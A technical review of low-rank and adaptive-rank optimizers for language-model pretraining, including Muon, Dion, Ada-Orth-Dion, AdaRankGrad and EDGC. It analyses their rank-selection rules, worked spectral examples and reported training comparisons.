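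The absolute threshold complicates the comparison because most of the deeper layers had no singular values above the larger thresholds and practically stopped training. The loss of 3.875 therefore partly reflects frozen layers rather than missing weak directions. The run at τ = 0.0001 is a fairer test. Its 96% is an average over matrices, and a frozen matrix would count as zero, so at most about 4% of the matrices can have been frozen at a typical step. Similar arithmetic supports the best bottom-targeted result. A matrix that received ordinary Muon in full would count as 100%, so with an average of 13%, at most about one matrix in eight can have received it.

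The three worst bottom-targeted results are less reliable. Goyal and Ramkumar traced their loss spikes to the feed-forward output matrices, which these thresholds never lifted. A hard batch near step 1,020 passed through those matrices without normalization. The top-targeted and bottom-targeted runs also don't split the same spectrum, because each run develops its own momentum. At τ = 0.0001, the top-targeted update lifted 28% of the directions, but the bottom-targeted one lifted only about 30%, not the remaining 72%.

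All these runs used the same small transformer and fewer than a billion tokens. They don't measure what Dion would lose at a similar rank, because Dion has error feedback.

The same method gave the opposite result in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The important singular values were mostly above one, so orthogonalizing the strong directions shrank them. Top-targeting with τ = 1 reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for Muon, while bottom-targeting did about as well as SGD. The two experiments are easier to reconcile in terms of relative strength, because the successful variant in each made the strong directions less dominant, by raising the weak ones in the language model and lowering the strong ones in the image network.

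### Random and inverted spectra

A good update doesn't need a flat spectrum like Muon's, in which all singular values are equal. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) tested an optimizer called Kaon that keeps the gradient's directions but replaces its singular values with essentially random numbers. Kaon scales the matrix to a total size of one, then applies the map x → 4.1x(1 − x²)² to every singular value five times. The map is chaotic, so nearly equal singular values end up far apart, anywhere between 0 and about 1.2.

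A second optimizer, Freon, raises each strength σ to the power 1 − 2c. Muon^p belongs to the same family, with p = 1 − 2c. The table shows the effect on two directions whose strengths start at a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

| Update | New strength | Ratio of originally strong to originally weak |
|---|---|---|
| SGD (c = 0) | σ | 1,000 to 1 |
| Muon^p with p = 1/3 (c = 1/3) | σ^(1/3) | 10 to 1 |
| Muon (c = 1/2) | 1 | 1 to 1 |
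| Freon with c = 2/3 | σ^(−1/3) | 1 to 10 |
| Freon with c = 3/4 | σ^(−1/2) | 1 to 32 |

When c is above 1/2, Freon inverts the spectrum, so it takes its largest steps along the weakest directions. Shumaylov and colleagues compared Muon, Kaon and Freon with c = 2/3 and 3/4 on NanoGPT, tuning each optimizer's learning rates and averaging over three seeds. Kaon closely matched Muon. In a separate sweep on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Kaon and Freon with c around 2/3 also matched Muon. Nearly all values of c above zero gave similar results in that sweep, as long as the update suppressed the largest singular values enough.

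These results don't support low-rank updates, because neither Kaon nor Freon drops any directions. If the strengths were spread evenly between zero and one, Kaon's update would have an effective rank of about 82% of the maximum. The strengths also change between training steps, so a direction that gets a small update now may get a large one soon after. Kaon doesn't randomize the very weakest directions, though, because the map multiplies a tiny strength by only about 4.1 per round, or 1,160 over five rounds. A direction that starts at 0.00001 of the matrix's size therefore ends up at about 0.01.

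Removing the strongest directions helps less if the rest of the spectrum stays uneven. TruncatedSGD, another of the paper's optimizers, sets the top 0.1–10% of singular values to zero and rescales what remains to the original size. It did better than SGD but worse than Muon. Goyal and Ramkumar's best bottom-targeted run also nearly removed the top directions, but it flattened all the others, which probably explains why it did so much better.

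Shumaylov and colleagues also found that gradients from different batches agree most, relative to their noise, in the middle of the spectrum. This fits the threshold experiment, where a model could do without the few strongest directions but trained poorly when only the weakest 30% or so received full-size steps. Keeping only the strongest directions may therefore retain some noisy ones and drop weaker but more reliable ones. The researchers also tried to adjust the weighting exponent at every step, but failed because the best value varied too much between batches.

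Dong and Sawin found a clearer advantage for flat updates. When they trained a 135-million-parameter model from scratch, Muon^p did worse than Muon. The flat update also did better when they computed both updates from an exact SVD, so the approximation that Muon^p uses to avoid an SVD doesn't explain the result. This conflicts somewhat with the finding that nearly all positive values of c work similarly, since p = 1/3 is the same as c = 1/3. The GPT-2 sweep used only 4,096 tokens per step, which makes the gradients noisy, and that noise might hide differences between exponents.

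Muon^p partly preserves the spectrum, and switching to it from Muon for the last 500 steps of pretraining lowered the validation loss at several model sizes. Dong and Sawin interpret the switch as a learning-rate cut that mainly affects weak directions. If those directions contain mostly batch noise by then, smaller steps along them would help, even though their share of the gradient's energy grows during the cooldown.

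Flat updates also lost their advantage in fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved 48.3% within eight attempts after fine-tuning with Muon^p, 46.4% with AdamW and 41.8% with Muon. The order was the same for a model that Dong and Sawin had pretrained with Muon, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers can't fully explain it. The exact exponent p mattered little in a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned on web text, where the losses for different values were within 0.01 of each other. Fine-tuning results are therefore a poor basis for deciding how much of the spectrum to keep in pretraining.

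### How much the leading directions contribute

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, measured which directions lower the loss during ordinary training. A small weight update ΔW changes the loss by approximately the sum of the eigenvalues of ½(GᵀΔW + ΔWᵀG), where G is the gradient and each eigenvalue is one direction's contribution. At every step, they added up the k contributions with the largest absolute values in each layer. They called the total over the whole run the top-k loss. To make the approximation accurate, they applied it to a running average of the weights, which removes most of the oscillation between steps.

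In a four-layer Llama-style model trained on WikiText-103 with Adam, the top 60 directions accounted for most of the loss reduction throughout training. At a width of 2,048, the largest tested, those 60 were about 3% of the directions. Their contribution hardly changed with width. Wider models improved mainly through the remaining directions, which became more important later in training.

Under Muon, the contributions were spread over many more directions. Some of this follows from orthogonalization, which makes each contribution proportional to σ instead of σ². But in a GPT-2 model trained on FineWeb with Muon at close to the best learning rate, the leading directions behaved more as they had under Adam. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the layers still trained with AdamW, such as the input and output layers, dominated in that case.

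The Adam result, a working rank of 60, doesn't show what would happen if an optimizer dropped all the other directions. Later gradients depend on earlier updates, so directions that contribute little now may make larger improvements possible later. For example, Goyal and Ramkumar's top-targeted runs lowered the loss faster than AdamW over the first hundred steps, then lost their lead within a few hundred. The top 60 directions can also change at every step. They are the directions where the gradient and update agree most, which are not necessarily the gradient's strongest directions.

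The average loss can also hide what a network learns through the weaker directions. Ghosh and colleagues split each direction's contribution by training example in a two-layer network on CIFAR-10. The network learned visually simple images almost entirely through the leading directions, while the most complex images depended on many weaker ones. They have not yet done the same for text, so it is unclear whether the harm from a low-rank optimizer would fall mostly on a language model's performance on rare or difficult passages.

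### Keeping the discarded part

Nakamori and colleagues tested what happens when Dion throws away the part of the gradient outside its chosen directions. They trained a 45-million-parameter GPT-2 on WikiText-103 for 30,000 steps at a working rank of 64, with one seed per setting. In their version, the stored residual R follows

R ← β(I − PPᵀ)(G + R),

where the columns of P are the chosen output patterns. With β = 0 the optimizer discards everything outside them, and with β = 1 it keeps all of it for the next step.

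| β | Validation loss | Reported size of R relative to G | Largest steady size under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.554 | – | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.982 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.978 | 3.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 3.056 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 3.111 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.177 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3.293 | 0.3 | no limit |

Keeping the whole residual lowered the loss by 0.261 compared with discarding it, and setting β = 0.1 lowered it by another 0.315. Nakamori and colleagues attribute the second gain to implicit momentum. The parts of the gradient left out at successive steps are nearly unrelated to each other, so the residual behaves like a random walk. Some of it falls within the directions chosen at the next step, where it acts like momentum built from earlier batches. They estimate the coefficient of this momentum as the square of the share of the buffer outside the chosen directions. That share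 was about 0.35 in Dion, which gives a coefficient of 0.12.

A version with ordinary momentum of 0.95 and no residual did worse than Dion with β = 0.3, reaching 3.162 against 3.056. Nakamori and colleagues attribute the difference to the residual's influence on which directions Dion chooses. But according to their appendix, the ordinary momentum is also applied before compression, so it should influence that choice too.

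The implicit-momentum explanation doesn't fit the sweep well. It predicts a best β of about 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3, but the best tested value was 0.1, and 0.05 was almost as good. The reported residual sizes are a bigger problem. By the formula, R can't exceed β times the sum of the sizes of G and the previous R. If the gradient's size is steady, R can't stay above β/(1 − β) times that size, which is the limit in the last column. At β = 0.1, the reported residual is about 29 times too large. It is also hard to see how storing 5% of the discarded part could improve the loss by 0.57 over storing none.

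The numbers would make more sense if the code used β differently from the formula. In the original Dion, 1 − μ is the fraction of the used part that the optimizer removes from its buffer. If β were that fraction here, 0.05 and 0.1 would correspond to μ = 0.95 and 0.9, which are common momentum settings, and the buffer would grow as β fell, as reported. The row for β = 0 would then have to come from a separate setting with no stored residual. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the improvement from 3.293 to 2.978 comes from tuning ordinary momentum and doesn't show that an optimizer should forget most of what it discards.

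Under either interpretation, storing the removed part worked better than discarding it. But the 0.261 gap probably overstates the value of the weak directions themselves, because the run without a residual had no memory of earlier batches. Adding ordinary momentum to that run more than closed the gap. The best β also may not carry over to Orth-Dion, for which Nakamori and colleagues estimate an implicit-momentum coefficient of only 0.00005.

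## How adaptive methods set the rank

In GaLore, PowerSGD and Dion, the user chooses the working rank, while adaptive methods compute it during training. They measure a property of the gradient or momentum, convert the measurement into a rank with a formula, and keep that rank between a lower and an upper bound. Most measure how concentrated the singular values are, but EDGC measures the spread of the gradient's individual entries, and DRAM follows a preset schedule. Their formulas can give very different ranks for the same matrix.

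### Keeping a share of the energy

AdaRankGrad chooses an energy rank. It treats every block separately:

1. Multiply the gradient G (m × n) by a random matrix with r_max columns, and make the resulting columns perpendicular and of length one. This gives a set of candidate directions, Q.
2. For a trial rank r, let Qᵣ be the first r columns of Q. Compute the share of energy that they miss, ‖G − QᵣQᵣᵀG‖F² / ‖G‖F².
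3. Search between the bounds for the smallest r whose missing share is no more than a threshold.
4. Run Adam in these r directions, as in GaLore, until the projected gradient becomes smaller than a cutoff. Then return to step 1.

Refael and colleagues set the threshold to 0.48 for pretraining, so the optimizer may discard almost half of the energy at each refresh. But their pseudocode compares the threshold with the square root of the missing share, which would allow it to discard only 23%. For the matrix with one strength of 10 and 99 of 1, this raises the rank from 5 to 55. The pseudocode also has an error in its search for the rank. When the trial rank misses too much energy, the search lowers the upper limit instead of raising the trial rank, so it always ends at the lower bound. The code used in the experiments presumably differs from the pseudocode.

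AdaRankGrad tends to set the rank higher than the true energy rank because of its candidate directions. The first column of Q is a random mixture of all the gradient's directions, weighted by their strengths. With equal random weights, this mixture would capture about 25% of the energy in the same example, while the strongest direction alone holds 50%.

Its rank also depends on the initial rank. Raising the initial rank from 4 to 8 on eight fine-tuning tasks increased the average rank from just under 4 to between 5.33 and 7.77. The initial rank of 4 must have limited at least some layers, because raising it would have made no difference if fewer than four directions had always been enough to meet the threshold.

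Refael and colleagues plotted the chosen rank only for fine-tuning, but their memory estimates allow a rough estimate for pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, the weights and optimizer state took up 4.38 GB with GaLore at rank 512 and 3.62 GB with AdaRankGrad. The weights account for about 2.6 GB of each total, so AdaRankGrad's optimizer state was about 43% smaller. Optimizer state grows at most in proportion to rank, so AdaRankGrad's average rank must have been at least about 43% below GaLore's. The same calculation gives only about 9% at 130 million parameters. A low average doesn't show that the gradient lost rank during the run, because a threshold of 0.48 could give a low rank from the first step.

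### Entropy of the leading directions

Ares, the optimizer that Chen and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning, uses an entropy where AdaRankGrad uses a threshold. At every step and for every weight matrix, it approximates the leading singular values of the gradient with a few rounds of power iteration. It then computes

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) and r̂ = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)).

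Because r̂ varies from batch to batch, Ares smooths it with a running average, z ← cz + (1 − c)r̂. The rank is z / (1 − cᵗ), rounded and limited to between 1 and a maximum k. Dividing by 1 − cᵗ corrects for z starting at zero. Ares keeps that many directions of the gradient and runs AdamW on the result. AdamW's averages are still full-size matrices, so this saves no optimizer memory, and the applied update can have a higher rank than the reduced gradient.

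Ares computes its entropy only over the directions it has extracted, 74 in the settings described earlier. For the matrix with one strength of 10 and 99 of 1, the squared-strength formula gives about 20 over the full spectrum but about 12 over the 74 strongest directions. The 12 strongest directions hold 56% of the matrix's energy. In a flat spectrum, r̂ equals the number of directions, and Ares keeps as many as its ceiling allows. The entropy rule therefore sets no fixed limit on how much energy is discarded.

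Ada-Orth-Dion, the adaptive version of Orth-Dion, applies a similar rule to pretraining. Nakamori and colleagues wanted to avoid any extra decomposition, so they reuse the matrix R = BᵀP (n × r) that Dion already computes from its buffer B. Each block has its own rank, which the optimizer updates as follows:

1. Measure the length ℓᵢ of each column of R, and treat these lengths as singular values.
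2. Compute e, the exponential of the entropy of the shares ℓᵢ / (ℓ₁ + … + ℓᵣ).
3. Smooth it: ē ← αe + (1 − α)ē.
4. Multiply ē by a buffer factor γ, round up, and limit the result to the range from r_min to r_max.
5. Round to a multiple of 8, which suits GPUs, and shorten or pad the thin matrices to the new rank.

Suppose a block has a working rank of 384, which is also r_max. Its smoothed estimate is 330, the new estimate is 300, and α is 0.1. The smoothed estimate becomes 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 330 = 327. With γ = 1.1, the target is 359.7, which rounds up to 360. This is within the bounds and already a multiple of 8, so the optimizer drops 24 directions.

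With γ = 1.425, the target would be 466, the upper bound would reduce it to 384, and the rank would not change. Nakamori and colleagues give γ as 1.1 when they describe the method, but as 1.425 in their settings for the 320-million-parameter run. A block's rank drops below the upper bound once its smoothed estimate falls below about 350 with γ = 1.1, or about 270 with γ = 1.425.

### Testing the Ada-Orth-Dion estimate

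Column lengths equal singular values only if each column of P matches one of the buffer's output patterns. Suppose the buffer has strengths 10 and 1, and the columns of P span both output patterns but are rotated by 45° relative to them. Each column of P then mixes the two patterns equally, so both columns of R have length √((10² + 1²) / 2) ≈ 7.1. The estimated effective rank is 2.0, the highest possible value for two columns, while the true shares of 10/11 and 1/11 give 1.36.

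Power iteration would correct this error quickly. If the buffer stayed the same, the columns would almost match the singular vectors at the next step, and the estimate would be 1.36. Directions of similar strength take much longer to separate, but mixing them hardly changes the column lengths. The error therefore probably matters mostly when the buffer's leading directions change a lot between steps.

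A more persistent problem is that the estimate covers only the directions Dion has kept. It can never exceed the working rank, and cutting the rank lowers the next estimate. The table shows the rank that repeated updates would reach for four fixed spectra, each with 768 singular values, from a starting rank of 384. The calculation assumes exact singular values, removes the weakest kept directions first, rounds to the nearest multiple of 8 with ties going up, and omits r_min.

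| Singular values | Effective rank, all directions | Estimate at rank 384 | Final rank, γ = 1.1 | Final rank, γ = 1.425 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 of 1 | 768 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| 100 of 1, 668 of 0.1 | 419 | 214 | 120 | 192 |
| each 1% smaller than the last | 269 | 244 | 176 | 328 |
| 5 of 32, 763 of 1 | 506 | 193 | 8 | 8 |

The working rank keeps falling until the remaining directions are nearly equal in strength, with an effective rank of about 1/γ of the working rank (91% for γ = 1.1 and 70% for γ = 1.425). The final rank therefore depends heavily on γ, and it doesn't follow the effective rank of the whole matrix. For example, the last spectrum has the second-highest effective rank in the table but ends up with the lowest working rank.

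Nakamori and colleagues intend the rule to approximate the layer's intrinsic dimensionality, their term for the highest rank at which their proof's condition on the spectrum holds. They argue that the effective rank stays near k when the spectrum drops sharply after k directions. In the second row, which has a tenfold drop after 100 directions, the first estimate is 214. With γ = 1.1, repeated cuts eventually bring the rank to 120, reasonably close to the drop, but smooth spectra have no such drop. Nakamori and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is a heuristic.

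In the pretraining run, which started at rank 384, the working rank averaged 357 over three seeds. It evidently did not collapse the way it does in the last row, so the kept directions must have been fairly even in most blocks. Dion's error feedback encourages this evenness, so a high working rank in Ada-Orth-Dion doesn't rule out a concentrated gradient.

The average also doesn't show how rank varies across blocks. If 80% of them stayed at the upper bound of 384 and the rest fell to 249, the average would still be 357. With γ = 1.425, many blocks could stay at the upper bound even if their estimates were well below 384.

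Nakamori and colleagues plot the average rank per block during training and label it effective rank. The plot appears to show working rank instead, because its curves for fixed-rank runs are flat "by construction". Only the working rank is constant by construction in such runs, and the effective rank of a buffer would vary. The plot therefore doesn't show whether the effective rank of the gradients or the updates changed during training.

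### Stable rank in low-rank Muon

*Low-Rank Orthogonalization for Large-Scale Matrix Optimization with Applications to Foundation Model Training* (He, Deng and Lu, 2025) uses stable rank to set the rank of a low-rank version of Muon. The optimizer keeps a full-size momentum buffer M (m × n). At each step it multiplies M by a random n × r matrix and orthonormalizes the resulting columns to get Q. It then orthogonalizes only the small matrix QᵀM and multiplies the result by Q, which gives an update of rank r.

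The adaptive version starts at r = 64. At every later step, it sets r to the stable rank of the previous momentum buffer, rounded to a multiple of 32 and kept between 64 and 256. It uses power iteration to find the largest singular value, which is needed to compute the stable rank. The rule applies to the matrices that Muon trains, while AdamW trains the embedding and output layers.

This rule may usually set the working rank to its lower bound, 64. The matrix with five strengths of 32 and 763 of 1 has a stable rank of 5.7, so it would get 64. Goyal and Ramkumar's momentum buffers were similarly concentrated and would most likely get 64 as well. If the buffers in He, Deng and Lu's models were similar, their adaptive optimizer was close to a fixed-rank one.

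Their convergence proof, however, assumes that the rank at each step is high enough to keep the sum of the omitted singular values below a tolerance that shrinks over time. Matching the stable rank does not guarantee this. The matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a stable rank of about 2, but a rank-2 approximation omits singular values that sum to 98, out of a total of 109.

He and colleagues checked the proof's condition in a 1-billion-parameter GPT-2 model at fixed ranks of 100, 200 and 400. In the query, key and value matrices of one layer, the omitted sum stayed below 1/√(k + 1) at each step k for 5,000 steps. But this limit is absolute, so multiplying the loss by a constant could change whether the gradients satisfy it without changing their rank. The omitted sum decreased only slightly as the rank rose from 100 to 400. Most of the omitted strength must therefore have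 been in directions beyond the 400th, which makes it hard to argue that a rank between 64 and 256 captures nearly everything.

### Entropy of the gradient's entries

EDGC, described in *Entropy-driven Dynamic Gradient Compression for Efficient LLM Training* (Yi, Duan and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the rank of PowerSGD, which compresses the gradients that devices exchange. It bases the rank on the entropy of the gradient's individual entries, treating them as draws from a probability density f and computing H = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx. This is different from the entropy of the singular values. Shuffling the entries of a rank-one matrix leaves H unchanged but generally makes the matrix full-rank.

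The rule aims to hold the size of the compression error constant. For a matrix of independent random entries with variance one, let g(r) be the error of the best rank-r approximation, which Yi and colleagues estimate from the known spectrum of large random matrices. The method then works as follows:

1. Before training, measure communication times and set r_max to the highest rank at which compression still saves time. Set r_min to between a sixth and a quarter of r_max.
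2. Train without compression for at least the first 10% of all iterations, and for longer if the formula in step 4 still gives a rank of r_max or more.
3. Average the entropy over windows of 1,000 iterations, using a quarter of the gradient's entries at every tenth iteration.
4. After each window, if the entropy has changed from H₀ to H₁, replace the rank r₀ with r₁ = g⁻¹(e^(H₀ − H₁) · g(r₀)).
5. Limit the change to a fixed step size, and keep the rank between r_min and r_max.

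Large runs often divide a model's layers into consecutive stages on different devices. The backward pass reaches stage 1 last, so it starts sending its gradients last. EDGC applies the entropy formula to stage 1 and gives later stages a higher rank, so that all stages finish sending at about the same time. The later stages' ranks therefore depend on timing as well as on the gradient.

Yi and colleagues motivate the method with measurements from BERT and a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. In both, the entropy of the gradient entries started high and then settled into a narrower range. It stayed between 3.3 and 4.3 after about 100,000 iterations in GPT-2, and between 1.8 and 3.8 after about 10,000 in BERT. The entries also became more concentrated around zero. Yi and colleagues conclude that gradients become easier to compress as training goes on.

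This conclusion doesn't follow from the entropy. To connect entropy with rank, they assume that the entries have a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The entropy is then

H = ln s + ½ ln(2πe),

which depends only on the scale of the entries. The factor e^(H₀ − H₁) in the rank formula reduces to s₀/s₁. If every entry of the gradient halves, its entropy falls by 0.69 and EDGC lowers the rank, although the singular values keep exactly the same proportions and the effective rank doesn't change. Yi and colleagues themselves attribute the narrowing of the distribution to smaller gradients near a minimum and to learning-rate decay. Real gradients have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so their entropy can also change with the shape of that distribution, but this too says nothing definite about the singular values.

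The formula is very sensitive to scale. In one of their tests on GPT-2, the rank bounds were 16 and 64. For a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix, the best rank-64 approximation leaves an error of 89% of the matrix's size, and the best rank-16 approximation leaves 97%. Because these errors are so close, shrinking the entries by about 8% lowers the rank from 64 to 16. Shrinking them by 11% lowers it to zero, because the entire gradient is then smaller than the permitted error. The entropy that Yi and colleagues measured in GPT-2 spanned a range of one unit, and a fall of that size corresponds to a 63% reduction in the entries.

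The bounds and the step limit must therefore control much of EDGC's behavior in practice. Communication times from the same test suggest that the rank averaged at most 37 after the warm-up, so it did not drop straight to 16 and stay there.

Yi and colleagues argue that their random-matrix model is conservative because the singular values of real gradients fall off faster and leave a smaller error. The error is smaller at any given rank, but it still changes with the rank. Suppose the 16 strongest directions of a gradient hold 70% of its energy and the 64 strongest hold 90%. If the gradient's entries shrink by 8% and the rank falls from 64 to 16, the error grows by about 59%. It stays below the permitted limit only because that limit is nearly as large as the original gradient.

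Another of their observations suggests a higher rank later in training. In GPT-2, the correlations between parts of the gradient were strong after 1,000 iterations and much weaker after 11,000. Low-rank compression exploits such correlations, so when they weaken, a fixed number of directions should capture a smaller share of the gradient. Yi and colleagues instead take the weaker correlations as a sign that the model tolerates compression better at that stage. They also found that the error at a fixed rank decreased during training. Dividing that error by the size of the gradient would show whether compression became more accurate or the gradients just became smaller.

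### Dividing a fixed budget

*DRAM* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory-saving version of Muon that keeps the total working rank fixed but changes how the directions are chosen. It divides training into periods and selects k directions at the start of each. Of these, r are principal directions, the strongest output patterns of the current gradient, and the other q are random directions perpendicular to them. The optimizer restarts its momentum in this subspace, orthogonalizes it there, and projects the result back to full size.

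In period s of S, counting from zero, the default schedule sets

q = max(⌊s · k / (S − 1)⌋, 1) and r = k − q.

Bai and colleagues used a total of 256 directions for pretraining. With this total, DRAM starts with 255 principal directions and one random direction, has 128 of each halfway through, and has only random directions at the end. The schedule is the same for every block and depends only on the step count, not on the measured gradient.

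Bai and colleagues based this schedule on measurements from a 60-million-parameter model trained with full-rank Muon. They computed what share of the sum of the gradient's singular values 256 directions could capture, which is a better measure for Muon than energy. During training, this share fell from 0.997 to 0.918 for the strongest 256 directions of the full gradient, where batch noise has little effect, and from 0.992 to 0.819 for directions chosen from a single batch.

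This is good evidence against lowering the rank over time, at least in a model of this size. Even with the best possible choice of directions, the share that 256 directions missed grew from 0.3% to 8.2%, so holding it at 0.3% would have required more directions. The growing gap between the two measurements also suggests that batch noise increasingly distorts the choice of directions late in training, when directions chosen from a single batch miss 18.1% of the total strength.

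To test whether random directions help, Bai and colleagues continued training from several checkpoints for 200 steps with different mixtures of principal and random directions. Replacing principal directions with random ones hurt early in training and helped later, whether the checkpoints came from full-rank Muon or a GaLore-style version. Over whole runs, however, the linear schedule lowered the validation loss by only about 0.001 compared with using principal directions throughout. An abrupt switch to random directions a quarter of the way through did slightly better, while using random directions from the start raised the loss by 0.008 to 0.009.

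### How the rules respond to a cooldown

A schedule that only lowers the rank would reach its lowest rank during the learning-rate cooldown, when Goyal and Ramkumar saw the effective rank of the gradient rise. The formulas above all allow the rank to increase. But EDGC and Ada-Orth-Dion start at their upper bounds, so an increase can only undo earlier cuts, and Ares cannot exceed its ceiling.

The table compares the rules on the earlier cooldown example, in which five steep directions shrink from strength 100 while 95 flat ones stay at 1. We assume the momentum has the same spectrum as the gradient, and use AdaRankGrad's threshold of 0.48 for the missing energy, a buffer factor of 1.1 for Ada-Orth-Dion, and a ceiling of 64 for Ares.

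| | Initial learning rate | One tenth | One hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the gradient | 12 | 66 | 100 |
| AdaRankGrad | 3 | 4 | 52 |
| Ares | 5 | 10 | 64 |
| Low-rank Muon | 64 | 64 | 96 |
| Ada-Orth-Dion | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| EDGC | starting rank | r_min | r_min |

When the learning rate falls to a tenth, the effective rank rises more than fivefold, but AdaRankGrad adds only one direction and Ares adds five. Both methods use squared strengths, so the five steep directions still dominate. The methods add many directions only once the steep ones have shrunk to about the level of the others.

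EDGC would adjust the rank the wrong way, sending the fewest directions when the gradient is spread over the most. At a tenth of the learning rate, the gradient's entries become about nine times smaller, so their entropy falls by 2.2. This is far more than the formula needs to cut the rank to its lower bound, although the step limit would spread the cut over several windows.

With γ = 1.1 and rounding to the nearest multiple of 8, Ada-Orth-Dion can never raise a block's rank once it is 24 or below. In the table, the rank has already settled at 8 before the cooldown begins. Even if those eight directions become equally strong, the estimate is 8 and the target is 9, which rounds back to 8. A higher r_min or a larger γ would prevent this, and the reported run stayed far above such ranks.

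An optimizer may not need to raise its rank every time the effective rank rises, since some of the growing tail could be batch noise. But the threshold experiments on small models suggest that weak directions can help a great deal, so an adaptive method should at least be able to detect when it is leaving out more of them. Dion could do this with little extra computation when one device holds the whole buffer. The squared column lengths of R add up to exactly the energy that the kept directions capture, even when P is rotated, so subtracting this sum from the buffer's total energy gives the energy left out. This would be harder in data-parallel training, because each device has its own buffer, and the energy of the average buffer can't be computed from the energies of the separate ones.

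## Training runs that compare low-rank with full-rank optimizers

In the most carefully controlled comparison of adaptive and fixed rank, the adaptive-rank optimizer did better than full-rank AdamW but worse than full-rank Muon. Other papers report low-rank methods that match or beat full-rank training, but in several of them, better tuning would improve the Adam baseline by more than the reported gap.

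A fair comparison trains every method on the same number of tokens and repeats each run with several random seeds to show how much of a difference could be chance. It also tunes the learning rate separately for each method, because the best value depends on the size and spectrum of the updates. The full-rank baseline needs to be named, because the performance gap between two full-rank optimizers can be larger than the loss from limiting rank. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a perplexity of 16.52 with plain Adam and 13.97 with a stabilized version. GaLore reached 15.57 on the same 13.1 billion tokens, which was better than plain Adam but worse than the stabilized version.

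Some papers report loss and others report perplexity. The difference in loss between two runs is the logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities, so a gap of 0.01 in loss is a difference of about 1% in perplexity.

### Dion and Orth-Dion against Muon and AdamW

Nakamori and colleagues meet most of these conditions. They trained the same 320-million-parameter Llama 3 model in every run, using 3.2 billion tokens of C4 over 6,100 steps of about half a million tokens each. They swept the learning rates of AdamW, Muon and Dion and ran three seeds per setting. The ranges below are two standard deviations across seeds. The largest possible rank is 768.

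| Optimizer | Working rank | Validation loss | Perplexity | Gap to Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | full | 3.255 ± 0.010 | 25.92 | – |
| AdamW | full | 3.348 ± 0.055 | 28.46 | 0.093 |
| Dion | 96 | 3.387 ± 0.009 | 29.58 | 0.132 |
| Dion | 192 | 3.345 ± 0.002 | 28.37 | 0.090 |
| Dion | 384 | 3.310 ± 0.004 | 27.39 | 0.055 |
| Orth-Dion | 96 | 3.380 ± 0.003 | 29.37 | 0.125 |
| Orth-Dion | 192 | 3.338 ± 0.005 | 28.16 | 0.083 |
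| Orth-Dion | 384 | 3.303 ± 0.007 | 27.20 | 0.048 |
| Ada-Orth-Dion | 357 on average | 3.282 ± 0.004 | 26.62 | 0.027 |

In these runs, doubling the rank lowers the loss by 0.035 to 0.042, while the correction that turns Dion into Orth-Dion lowers it by 0.007 at each of the three ranks. Based on the effect of doubling, raising the rank by 12–15% would lower the loss about as much as the correction does.

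Ada-Orth-Dion's loss is 0.066 lower than AdamW's. AdamW's results varied at least five times as much between seeds as any other optimizer's, which suggests that its chosen learning rate of 0.012 was close to unstable. Ada-Orth-Dion's loss is below the lower end of AdamW's range, 3.293, but the losses of Dion and Orth-Dion at rank 384 fall within that range. A steadier AdamW run might therefore have matched the fixed-rank methods.

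Muon's loss was 0.027 lower than Ada-Orth-Dion's, a small gap but well outside the variation between seeds. Tuning could change the gap in either direction. Muon did best at a learning rate of 0.016, the highest in the sweep, so a higher rate might have improved it. Ada-Orth-Dion reused Dion's settings without any tuning, so it might have improved too. At rank 384, Ada-Orth-Dion finished 0.028 below Dion and reached Dion's best loss in 18.3% fewer steps. Since the gap between Muon and Ada-Orth-Dion is about the same size, Muon would probably reach Ada-Orth-Dion's best loss with a similar reduction in steps.

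These percentages probably overstate the real savings. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which brings it close to its minimum well before the last step. The loss changes slowly late in the run, so a small difference in final loss corresponds to many steps. Someone who planned a shorter run from the start would also lower the learning rate earlier, and Dion might lose little from that.

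The rank limit also applies to less than half of this model's parameters. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 768, the input and output vocabulary matrices hold about 197 million parameters. Muon and the Dion variants train such layers with element-wise updates. The attention and feed-forward matrices, where the rank limit does apply, hold about 127 million. In a large model, nearly all the parameters are in attention and feed-forward matrices, so the same rank fraction could have a larger effect on the loss.

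An appendix contradicts the main result, reporting that column normalization with error feedback, as in Dion, "empirically outperforms" Orth-Dion with error feedback. It gives no losses for this comparison, but attributes the advantage to implicit momentum from Dion's larger residual. The two results might come from different settings. The 320-million-parameter runs extended Microsoft's Dion code, whose buffer has built-in momentum, whereas the paper's simplified algorithm gets momentum only from the residual. If so, the correction would help only when the optimizer already has enough momentum. Running both versions with and without ordinary momentum would test this.

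### A lower rank with a lower loss

Every block in the Ada-Orth-Dion runs had a working rank of at most 384, so it could never use more directions per step than a block in the fixed-rank runs. Ada-Orth-Dion's final loss was still 0.021 lower. Based on the trend across fixed ranks, cutting the rank from 384 to 357 should have raised the loss by about 0.004. Orth-Dion would have needed a rank of roughly 580 to lower the loss by 0.021 through rank alone.

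Nakamori and colleagues present adaptive rank mainly as a way to offset the extra computation of the QR step, but this doesn't explain why adaptive rank would lower the loss. At least four explanations are possible, and a different control run could test each one.

| Possible cause | Control run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The adaptive code differs in other ways, such as how it orthogonalizes and groups blocks | Adaptive code with every rank held at 384 | Loss near 3.282 |
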